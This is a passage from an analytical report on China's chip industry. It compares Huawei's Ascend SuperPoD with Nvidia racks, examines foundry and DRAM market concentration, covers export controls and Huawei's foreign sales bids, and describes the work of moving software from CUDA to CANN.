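### Why 8,192 linked chips are not comparable with 72

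The SuperPoD takes Huawei's practice of linking many weak chips much further. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend chips, compared with the 72 processors in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Huawei describes the SuperPoD as one logical machine made up of many physical ones, and says it can meet demand for computing with the process nodes available in mainland China.

Huawei's machine has more than 100 times as many chips as one NVL72 rack, but each chip is much slower. Its 8,192 Ascend 950s have the same FP8 performance as 468 Rubins, or six and a half NVL72 racks, at 17.5 PFLOPS per Rubin.

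The networks differ too. An NVL72 rack has a non-blocking network, which means all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once, regardless of which chips are exchanging data. That speed is 0.9 TB/s per chip for Blackwell and 1.8 TB/s for Rubin. Huawei achieved a non-blocking network with the 384 chips of its CloudMatrix 384, at 0.4 TB/s per chip, but Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do so with 8,192 chips.

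The larger system instead connects its chips in a hierarchy. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. Huawei's figure of 2 TB/s per chip, or 1 TB/s in each direction, is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network. Data for a distant chip must also cross shared links, where it may have to wait. Huawei does not publish the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how serious the congestion is.

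Nvidia's customers also need more than 72 chips for large jobs, so they connect racks through a separate network, at 0.1 TB/s per chip with Blackwell. Both companies therefore offer fast links between nearby chips and slower ones between chips further apart. The fair comparison is between one Atlas 950 SuperPoD and about seven Rubin racks, but the published data can't show which would finish a given job sooner.

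Large groups of chips do help with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised parts (experts) and sends each token to only a few. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip holds fewer weights and reads less from memory. The messages between chips are small, so low-bandwidth links slow the system less. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei's cloud business uses to serve several such models on 384 chips.

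DeepSeek raised the 950DT's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, partly by using this method to spread the experts over 64 cards instead of 32, TecnoAndroid reports. But a single Nvidia rack could also hold 64 chips. DeepSeek warns in documentation quoted by TMTPost that larger groups eventually add more communication overhead than they save in memory traffic. The best public evidence for linking weak chips is therefore of little use for judging machines with thousands of them.

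Huawei keeps announcing larger systems, including a SuperPoD for 15,488 Ascend 960s and clusters of up to 100,000 chips. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, quoted by The Straits Times, says such system design is narrowing the "effective gap". He may be right, since a better network lets customers use more of their chips' rated speed, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. Even if Huawei's customers got twice as large a share of their chips' rated performance as Nvidia's customers, Nvidia's total usable output would still be 13 times as large. Huawei's customers probably get a smaller share at present, because its software is less mature.

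### Electricity

Ascend chips also need more electricity for the same work. Tom's Hardware expects this to make SuperPoDs unattractive wherever buyers can get Nvidia or AMD chips. The usual reply is that China has enough electricity to tolerate the inefficiency.

Cheap electricity helps with operating costs, but the price of the chips matters far more. A B200 uses 2.17 kW, including its share of cooling and other overheads, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). If an Ascend 950DT uses the same amount and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, each card uses about $1,100 of electricity a year. Replacing one B200 with 2.7 Ascends would then add about $2,000 a year for power, but $63,000 for the extra cards.

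More electricity would not relieve China's shortage of chips. At 2.17 kW each, all 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 would need 3.3 gigawatts, about a thousandth of China's generating capacity. DeepSeek is building a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia and wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for it, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them.

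### Serving models and training them

Chinese chips are already good enough to serve advanced models to the public. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, only Huawei's and Nvidia's software could run it properly on the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. Only Nvidia's could do so for DeepSeek's previous generation. Part of DeepSeek's paid service ran on Huawei chips from the start. By July, domestic chips had more than half of China's AI chip market, although Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

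Training is harder because it uses a great deal of arithmetic, where Ascends are weakest, and needs thousands of chips to work in step for months. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. A researcher cited in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) estimates that moving an established project to Ascends adds at least 50% to its time and cost. DeepSeek has no plans to train models on the 160,000 chips for Inner Mongolia.

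The most direct evidence of what hardware Chinese companies use comes from their models. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers that depend on the hardware. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, recovered such traces from published models and looked for the hardware that would produce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Financial Express reports. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. However, it identifies only the chips that generated the random numbers, and a company could have used others later in training.

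The group estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months of training. Huawei makes enough chips for a training run of that size. Matching the rated FP8 speed of 5,000 B200s, for example, would take about 22,500 of its 950DTs, or 7% of Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 output. Developers are more likely to be held back by software, reliability and the income they would lose by taking those chips away from paying users.

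Some AI training has already moved to Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on them and reports that more laboratories are trying them for the earlier phases of training. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power adds pressure to switch, and executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship on Huawei chips and Alibaba its next Qwen models on chips of its own design. A leading model from either company trained entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence of a narrowing gap than any rating on Huawei's roadmap.

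## What "more competitive" and "more fragmented" mean, tested on older chips and memory

Whether Chinese factories make hardware markets more competitive depends on what changes for buyers. If DeepSeek and Alibaba move their training to Chinese chips, Nvidia will lose customers, but chip buyers in Europe or India may see no difference.

A market becomes more competitive when buyers have more real alternatives, can switch between them more easily, or pay less because sellers fear losing them. A real alternative is a seller that makes a suitable product, has some left to sell, and is free and willing to sell it to the buyer. A market becomes more fragmented when barriers stop one group of buyers from buying from the sellers that serve another. These barriers can be laws, such as export controls, tariffs or purchase bans, but incompatible software or a supplier's policy of serving home customers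 first can have the same effect.

Competition and fragmentation can increase together. A country that shut out foreign chips but had five good chipmakers of its own would have a competitive market in a fragmented world. Samirul Ariff Othman's forecast of stronger competition inside each bloc is therefore internally consistent, though it may still be wrong.

### A concentration index that falls while nobody gains a choice

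Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all sellers' market shares in percent. A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose one company makes all the world's AI processors. China, with a quarter of world demand, then shuts that company out, and a Chinese company takes over its customers there. The world concentration index falls from 10,000 to 75² + 25² = 6,250, but every buyer still has only one supplier, and the Chinese buyers may have a worse one than before. The index for each of the two markets, calculated separately, is still 10,000.

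The same 6,250 can also describe situations that are much better for buyers:

| Situation | World index | Suppliers open to Chinese buyers | Suppliers open to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller serves the world | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A Chinese seller has all of a closed-off quarter | 6,250 | 1 | 1 |
| Same shares, but the foreign seller may also sell in China | 6,250 | 2 | 1 |
| Same shares, and both may sell anywhere | 6,250 | 2 | 2 |

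World market shares alone therefore cannot show whether competition has increased. That also depends on who can buy from whom and whether the sellers have anything left to sell.

### Foundry shares

TrendForce's latest foundry ranking covers the second quarter of 2026. The table combines the shares from that ranking, as listed in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), with the annual shares Evertiq published in March.

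| Share of world foundry revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 64.4% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Samsung | 9.4% | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| SMIC | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| UMC (Taiwan) | 5.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries (United States) | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Concentration index, these five only | 4,320 | 5,000 | 5,350 |

The foundry market has become more concentrated while China was building factories because of TSMC, whose share alone accounts for 98% of the concentration index in 2026. The Chinese foundries SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip together had 8.5% of the market in the second quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Hua Hong had 2.3% and Nexchip 0.8%.

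SMIC could soon pass Samsung in foundry revenue. It took in $3.2 billion in the third quarter, close to the $3.26 billion that Samsung's foundry earned in the second. But this would change little for buyers, because the two companies mostly sell different things. *只差0.5个百分点！中芯国际晶圆代工逼近三星* (张, 2026) reports that Samsung's share of the foundry market has fallen from 12.4% in early 2023, while SMIC's has stayed between 5.1% and 6.0%. Lin Haokui, an analyst quoted there, blames Samsung's troubles on poor early yields at 3 nm, which drove away important customers, and on clients' reluctance to show their designs to a company that also competes with them. SMIC has grown mainly on older processes, and a customer who gives up on Samsung's 3 nm process can't take the design to SMIC.

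Leaving out TSMC and Samsung, which make nearly all of the most advanced chips, gives a rough picture of the market for older ones. The other eight foundries in the top ten earned $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The three Chinese companies took 47% of that, up from 45% three quarters earlier, and the index for this group is about 1,900. The picture is rough because SMIC's revenue includes its 7 nm chips, and TSMC and Samsung also run older lines. Still, it suggests that Chinese foundries are gaining share in older chips even as their share of the whole market shrinks.

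### Older chips: a glut, then full factories

Mature-node chips, made on processes of 28 nm and above, go into cars, appliances and power supplies. TrendForce forecast in 2023 that China's share of world capacity at these nodes would grow from 29% that year to 33% in 2027.

Much of the new capacity arrived just as the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022 turned into a slump. Hua Hong's annual revenue fell from $2.5 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2024, even though it shipped more wafers, and its gross margin fell from 34% to 10%. SMIC's revenue per wafer fell by about another 4% in 2025. Foreign foundries also suffered. UMC's gross margin fell from 45% in 2022 to 33% in 2024, and GlobalFoundries' revenue fell from $8.1 billion to $6.75 billion. In 2025, SMIC's revenue grew 16.2%, compared with 5.5% at UMC and 0.6% at GlobalFoundries.

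These figures show buyers in a strong position, with many foundries competing to fill idle lines. They can't show how much of the fall China caused, because prices would have fallen in the slump even without new Chinese factories, and revenue per wafer also depends on which chips a foundry makes.

Few foreign companies bought directly from Chinese foundries. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC got 90% of its revenue from customers in China, 8% from American customers and 2% from the rest of the world, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The foreign 10% was about $300 million, or 0.5% of world foundry revenue. If foreign buyers gained from Chinese expansion, it was probably because UMC, GlobalFoundries and others offered them better terms to replace the Chinese orders they had lost to SMIC and Hua Hong.

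This pressure on prices disappeared in 2026, as AI data centres needed supporting chips and makers of televisions and PCs stocked up. TrendForce found that some mature capacity had become tight by the second quarter. Chip designers kept ordering partly because they expected higher prices and feared that AI orders would crowd them out, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). In the first half of the year, the ten largest foundries ran their production lines for 200 mm wafers, the size used for many older chips, at 88% of capacity. TrendForce reports that SMIC's capacity for one common type of power-management chip is booked until the end of 2027.

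Rivals also recovered. GlobalFoundries' revenue rose 13% in the year to the third quarter, to $1.9 billion, and its gross margin widened to 30.1% (Hsiao, 2026, *GlobalFoundries revenue rises 13% as data center demand offsets mobile decline*). Chinese competition had not driven it out of business by the end of 2026.

The six largest foundries have ranked in the same order since early 2024, so the market looked almost the same in the glut as in the shortage, but a buyer's position was very different. In 2024 a company with a 40 nm design could ask several foundries with idle lines for a quote. Two years later most of those foundries were nearly full. Some buyers could not have switched quickly in either year. Lin says bringing a new chip into cars usually takes two to three years because of the testing required.

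### Ordinary memory: CXMT's share of the market

DRAM is a better test because Chinese companies have gained more of the market and three companies used to control nearly all of it. CXMT had less than 1% of world DRAM revenue in 2023, according to Financial News' *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it had 10%, and the combined share of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had fallen from 94% to 87% in a year, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in CCPIT's *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (2026).

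Other reports, also citing Counterpoint, give CXMT only 7% for the same quarter. CXMT's accounts support the higher figure. It earned about 99 billion yuan (roughly $14.6 billion) in the quarter. TrendForce's data imply a world total of about $155 billion, so CXMT's share was 9.4%. The 7% figure was circulating in August, before CXMT published its half-year results, so it was probably an early estimate.

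By the third quarter CXMT had slipped to 9%. Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These shares give an index of about 2,800. If the other sellers had split CXMT's 9% in proportion to their size, the index would be about 3,300. That 500-point difference is large, since under the American guidelines authorities presume a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a market this concentrated.

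Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to fall further as Korean companies ship more HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory. That fall would not be evidence about competition in ordinary memory, because PC and phone makers don't use HBM. CXMT's share depends heavily on which part of the market is counted. Its low-power memory is in more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, according to a supply-chain source in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). But servers account for 60 to 65% of the DRAM market, and CXMT is only starting to win server customers.

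### Memory prices in the glut and in the shortage

In late 2024 there was too much DDR4, an older type of DRAM. CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, Fujian Jinhua, offered it at half price, which made new chips cheaper than ones recovered from old equipment (Shilov, *Chinese DRAM maker reportedly mulls DDR4 hike prices*). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron considered ending DDR3 and DDR4 production by the end of 2025, according to the same article. Buyers paid much less for a while but risked ending up with fewer sellers. A few months later, after PC and module makers had built up their stocks, CXMT was considering raising its prices.

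AI demand then caused a memory shortage. World DRAM revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). A year later it was $192.6 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). The amount of memory shipped grew only 4% over that year, according to Counterpoint data in TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* (2026). The average price per bit therefore rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level (192.6 ÷ 41.4 ÷ 1.04), while CXMT's market share nearly doubled.

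CXMT raised its prices along with everyone else. Its low-power chips for phones now cost at most a few percent less than SK Hynix's equivalents, and a trader in Shenzhen told Yicai that some of its products cost more than Samsung's. In the third quarter it made a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion, a margin of 46%. The smaller Taiwanese memory makers also raised prices. Nanya's revenue rose 60% in one quarter, mainly because of higher prices.

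CXMT may still have kept prices from rising further. Its revenue rose more than sevenfold over the year. If its prices rose as fast as the average, it shipped about 60% more memory. Since it started with about 5% of the market, that would have added nearly 3% to world supply, most of the 4% growth. This estimate is crude, because the average price includes HBM and CXMT sells almost none. But when a shortage is severe enough for prices to more than quadruple, a few percent of extra supply can matter a good deal.

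CXMT won most of its new customers without undercutting its rivals on price. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were moving capacity to HBM and server memory, which left Chinese phone makers looking for another supplier. Yicai's sources attribute CXMT's progress to both this shift and better products. CXMT's LPDDR5X phone memory, launched in 2025, matches the leaders' data rate.

### Did the memory reach buyers outside China?

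*Chinese Semiconductors Are Flooding the Market* (Song, 2026) reports that about 64% of CXMT's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside mainland China, up from 37% a year earlier. The title is misleading because that figure includes sales in Hong Kong, where many companies trade chips and settle payments in dollars. In all of 2025, sales outside the mainland and Hong Kong were only 3% of CXMT's revenue. The company did not publish a comparable figure for 2026. CafeF's *Chuyện chưa từng có* (2026) reports that about 90% of CXMT's capacity serves domestic customers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Lenovo. If so, foreign companies get about 10% of CXMT's output, or 1% of the world's DRAM.

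HP, Asus and Acer are among them. Around the middle of 2026 they finished testing CXMT's DRAM and began using small amounts in a few notebook models sold only outside the United States, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. CXMT charged them at least as much as Samsung does and would not take orders beyond the current quarter. The PC makers also worried about their main suppliers. One executive told Nikkei that, with three companies holding over 90% of the market, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment."

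CXMT is only a limited alternative for these companies. They have already done the months of testing that a new DRAM supplier requires, so switching will be easier in future. But they can't get much memory from CXMT now, and they think they could lose supplies from Samsung or SK Hynix if they buy more from it. Corsair and other sellers of memory modules are also using more CXMT chips, according to *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (Maruccia, 2026).

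Apple has tried twice to buy from Chinese memory makers, and failed for different reasons. In 2022 it approved YMTC's flash memory for iPhones sold in China because it was at least 20% cheaper than rival products. Apple dropped the plan after the United States put restrictions on YMTC that October, according to *Apple отказалась использовать китайские чипы памяти YMTC в iPhone из-за санкций США*, an article on the Russian regional site niasam.ru that cites Nikkei. A political barrier therefore kept Apple from buying from a suitable, cheaper supplier that had chips to sell.

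In 2026, Apple wanted to buy DRAM from CXMT. No law forbade this, but the Pentagon lists CXMT as a company with military ties. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says Apple therefore lobbied the US government for clearance. In August, Apple asked CXMT for a lower price than Samsung and SK Hynix charged. CXMT refused and quoted prices at least as high as theirs, according to Digital Trends' *New players are shaking up the memory industry*. When Apple came back, CXMT reportedly declined to quote at all. This time the main obstacle was the memory shortage. Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies had already signed long-term contracts for much of CXMT's output at higher prices.

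Gerke's *Nur für den lokalen Markt* reports that CXMT also turned down a Taiwanese server maker that wanted DDR5. It is unknown whether the Chinese government was involved in these refusals. A company short of capacity would probably favour its regular customers anyway, but foreign buyers are refused in either case. An analyst at the research firm Yole thinks China could take up to ten years to make most of the DRAM it needs.

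### How memory sold in China affects prices elsewhere

Memory made in China can affect foreign buyers even if none of it is exported. Suppose Chinese companies need 25 units of memory and the rest of the world needs 75, but foreign makers produce only 90. The world is 10 units short. If CXMT makes 10 units and sells them all in China, Chinese companies need only 15 from abroad. That leaves 75 for everyone else, which ends the shortage. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies, quoted by The Korea Times, similarly argues that Chinese suppliers do not need to flood foreign markets to put pressure on prices there.

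CXMT's growth frees up foreign memory for other buyers only if foreign memory can still enter China. If China had always been closed to foreign makers, they would have had no sales there for CXMT to replace. The foreign makers must also keep producing the same kind of memory. In 2026 they moved capacity to HBM and server memory, so much of the freed supply probably went to data centres rather than to makers of phones or laptops.

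Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Transsion and Lenovo also use CXMT's memory in phones and laptops they export, according to Song. Foreign consumers can therefore benefit from CXMT even though foreign manufacturers can hardly use it as a supplier.

Flash memory shows a similar pattern, although it already had five large foreign sellers, so a sixth matters less to buyers. YMTC's share of world revenue rose from 8% to 13% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese memory-chip makers see rapid rise in Q2* (2026). The Korea Times puts its share of second-quarter shipments at 16.5%, while other reporting puts it at 14%, but YMTC ranks third either way. TrendForce put Kioxia of Japan back in third place by revenue in the third quarter, but its ranking covers only publicly listed companies, and YMTC is not yet listed. The five companies in that ranking, reported in 聯合新聞網's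 *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026), had about 86% of the market, and YMTC probably had most of the remaining 14%.

YMTC now wants to sell drives for data centres. Counterpoint expects servers to bring in 39% of YMTC's revenue by 2028, up from almost nothing in 2024. MS Hwang of Counterpoint says the bigger question is whether any of the server customers will be outside China. South Korea's Samsung has already licensed YMTC's patents for bonding memory cells to their control circuits.

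### What could bring prices down

Prices would come under downward pressure again if AI demand slowed after the new factories opened. Khawaja thinks Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would then return capacity to ordinary DRAM and compete with a much stronger CXMT. She does not expect China to cause a glut soon, because its memory makers can't get enough equipment.

CXMT went from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to 240,000 in late 2025, a sixfold rise. The title of Maruccia's article suggests an eighteenfold rise because it compares monthly capacity in 2020 with a quarterly output of 720,000. Morgan Stanley thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM wafers. But Macquarie estimates that CXMT gets only 65% as much memory from a wafer as the leading processes do. Unless that improves, 15% of the wafers would yield about 10% of the memory.

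Long contracts would also delay any fall in prices for some buyers. Nearly half of DRAM purchases in late 2026 were made under multi-year agreements with price caps, according to TrendForce. Flash makers have promised about half of their 2027 output under similar agreements. The caps protect buyers while prices are rising, but if prices collapsed, customers committed to fixed volumes could not quickly move their orders to CXMT or YMTC.

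### From memory to AI processors

Like CXMT's factories, SMIC's advanced lines have more orders from Chinese customers than they can fill. Foreign buyers of memory and older chips got their best terms when factories had idle capacity, so SMIC is unlikely to offer them cheap advanced chips while Huawei and Cambricon are waiting for wafers.

The indirect effect on foreign buyers will probably be weaker for AI processors than for memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still sell a lot of memory in China, so each chip that CXMT sells there can free one of theirs for a buyer elsewhere. Nvidia has already lost most of the Chinese market to American export controls and Beijing's import restrictions, so more Ascend chips in Chinese data centres would free few Nvidia chips for other countries. The effect could be larger for phone processors, because Xiaomi and Oppo still use TSMC, but they would have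 to accept SMIC's much less dense process to free that capacity.

Switching suppliers is also much harder for AI processors than for memory. DRAM follows common standards, so after a few months of testing HP can put CXMT's chips in one batch of laptops and Samsung's in the next. CXMT can be two generations behind in manufacturing and still charge the full price, because a gigabyte that meets the standard does the same job whoever made it. With a weaker AI processor, a buyer needs more cards, more power and different software to do the same work.

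On the other hand, a new supplier would matter more to buyers of AI processors than to buyers of older chips, if they could use it. A ninth foundry for 40 nm chips adds little. But TSMC makes the processors of Nvidia and of its rivals AMD and Google, so a customer who switches between the three still depends on the same factories. Huawei's chips, made by SMIC, are one of the few alternatives that avoid this dependence, but hardly anyone outside China can currently buy them in quantity.

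## The case that Chinese capacity makes markets more competitive

Huawei wants to sell an alternative to American AI processors, and not only in China. At its annual conference in September 2026, rotating chairman Wang Tao promised to "offer the world a new option", The Straits Times reports. For that to give buyers outside China more competition, four things have to be true:

1. Chinese factories make more advanced chips than China needs.
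2. Buyers elsewhere may legally buy the surplus, and choose to.
3. The chips can do work that buyers now give to Nvidia's processors or TSMC's factories.
4. The rivalry lasts, instead of ending when one side drives out the other.

Foreign buyers could also gain indirectly, if Huawei's sales at home push Nvidia to cut prices or offer better products.

### Can China produce a surplus?

There is no surplus now. Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said at the same conference that the company could not make enough AI hardware even for China and so had no plans for a large expansion abroad. It sends limited volumes to a few countries with especially strong demand, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, a translated Reuters story. Xu had little reason to exaggerate the shortage, since doing so would discourage potential customers from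 waiting for Huawei.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of foundry capacity in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, AI memory may be roughly in balance while computing chips stay scarce, he said in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Zhao benefits from talk of shortages because he is raising prices. In August he said that SMIC's wafers were still much cheaper than the industry leaders' and that he wanted "fairer pricing", according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. But a company with wafers to dump would not ask customers to pay more. UDN's *中芯國際聯合CEO趙海軍開金口 示警2027年半導體產能緊缺* reports that SMIC also plans to add capacity to match its customers' plans. That makes SMIC less likely to cause a glut by itself.

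The national expansion targets could lead to one. If China reached the nearer target reported by Nikkei, 100,000 advanced wafers a month, and used them all for AI, it would make 30 million processors a year at the earlier illustrative rate of 25 Ascend 950s per wafer. The Straits Times reports that Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market could be worth 646 billion yuan by 2030. At September 2026 prices, that would buy only 2.6 million of Huawei's 950DT cards or 8 million of the cheaper 950PR.

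This comparison overstates the likely surplus. Phones need some of the wafers, and Huawei's later chips will use far more silicon. If each Ascend 980 takes six times as much silicon as a 950, the 30 million falls to 5 million. Cheaper chips would also attract more buyers, and many processors would still need scarce memory. A surplus around 2030 is possible if the factories meet their targets, but one before 2028 is very unlikely.

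Predictions about demand for computing have a poor record, so Zhao could be wrong too. In November 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power (Caixin Global, 2025), but ten months later Huawei could not fill its orders.

Beijing could also decide to export chips to gain a foothold abroad, even while its own companies go short. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a state-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology overseas. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, warned Congress in June 2025 not to take too much comfort from China's low output, given its global ambitions. But these exports would probably be too small for most foreign buyers to notice.

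### The search for foreign customers

Huawei's early offers were for low thousands of its older Ascend 910B chips, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand* from July 2025. The two largest prospects since then are government projects in Malaysia and Egypt.

| Country | Reported offer | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 910Bs (2025) | No interest |
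| Saudi Arabia | 910Bs (2025) | Talks described as advanced, no final deal |
| Thailand | 910Bs (2025) | Unclear |
| Malaysia | About 3,000 Ascends for a private project (2025) | Unclear; Huawei said it had shipped none |
| Malaysia | 910Cs for a government project (2026) | Leaning towards Huawei, no decision by 8 September |
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascends (2026) | No announced winner by late September |

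Malaysia wants to spend 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) on computing that keeps national data under its own control. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that if Malaysia picks Huawei, it will be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones. The United States has warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C could break American export rules. The most recent report on the choice is *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

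In Egypt, Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950s for training and another 600 chips for running models, all within 12 months, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). By late September, there was no public sign that the three companies had agreed to take part.

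These orders are tiny. The 2,008 chips for Egypt are 0.13% of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei could supply them despite the shortage at home. The Gulf states have struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips.

An American project can also quickly dwarf a Chinese one, as in Egypt. On 9 September, Egypt's communications minister announced that a private partnership would build a data centre with Nvidia technology. Arab News' *Egypt moves to build $1bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* gives the first phase as 20 megawatts over three years. At 2.17 kW per chip, that is enough power for about 9,200 of Nvidia's B200s, which would have about 20 times the rated FP8 speed of Huawei's proposal. The project appears to be separate from the tender Huawei entered, so Egypt may end up with both.

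American rules may send more buyers towards Huawei. After the licensing rule of 19 November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). A data centre in Kuala Lumpur now has a stronger reason to want a second supplier, but Huawei has almost nothing to sell.

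Customers can also rent computing power from Huawei, which in 2025 offered Gulf and Thai customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China. Tom's Hardware suggests that cloud access for researchers would make more sense for Huawei than a global sales campaign, because it would teach more people to use Huawei's software. But rented chips come out of the same limited supply, and a government that wants to keep its data within its borders cannot use a machine in China.

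### Moving from CUDA to CANN

A customer who switches from Nvidia to Huawei has to change software as well as chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its processors, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. Developers mostly write their models in Python, which calls ready-made libraries. The libraries run kernels, small programs that tell the chip how to move and process each block of data. Engineers tune a kernel to the memory and arithmetic units of one type of chip, so a fast Nvidia kernel is useless on an Ascend. Moving a model takes roughly these steps:

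1. Replace the Nvidia libraries with Huawei's, where equivalents exist.
2. Write new kernels for operations that CANN lacks or performs slowly.
3. Reorganise the traffic between chips to suit Huawei's network.
4. Check that the results match and, for training, that the system stays stable for weeks.

CANN has a bad reputation for this work. A Huawei researcher called it difficult and unstable, and a Chinese developer described programming the 910B as a road full of pitfalls, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*. Huawei sends engineers to help large customers such as Baidu and Tencent. It cannot easily do that for everyone, since it has already shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

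Shared software tools reduce the work each new customer must do to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei opened CANN to outside developers in August 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of two of its libraries, one for matrix multiplication and one for sending data between chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* explains that the matrix library keeps the same programming interface as the Nvidia version, so developers can reuse much of their code. DeepSeek also added direct support for the Ascend 950 to TileLang, a language for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA. Two months later it published the full system it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

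TileLang also works with Nvidia's chips, so a company that writes its kernels in TileLang can move to Huawei more easily and can also move back. This helps competition because neither seller can rely on the customer being unable to switch.

For now, the tools help foreign buyers less than Chinese ones. DeepSeek's matrix library requires an Ascend 950, while Malaysia is considering the older 910C. Most Ascends Huawei has sold so far are also older models.

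### Models that failed and models that worked

DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends is the best-known warning about training on Huawei's chips, but the record has improved since. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version of DeepSeek's V4, and that developers have trained more than 40 models directly on its platform. That count is hard to interpret without the models' size and quality, because training a small model is far easier than training a leading one. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, which will be a much better test.

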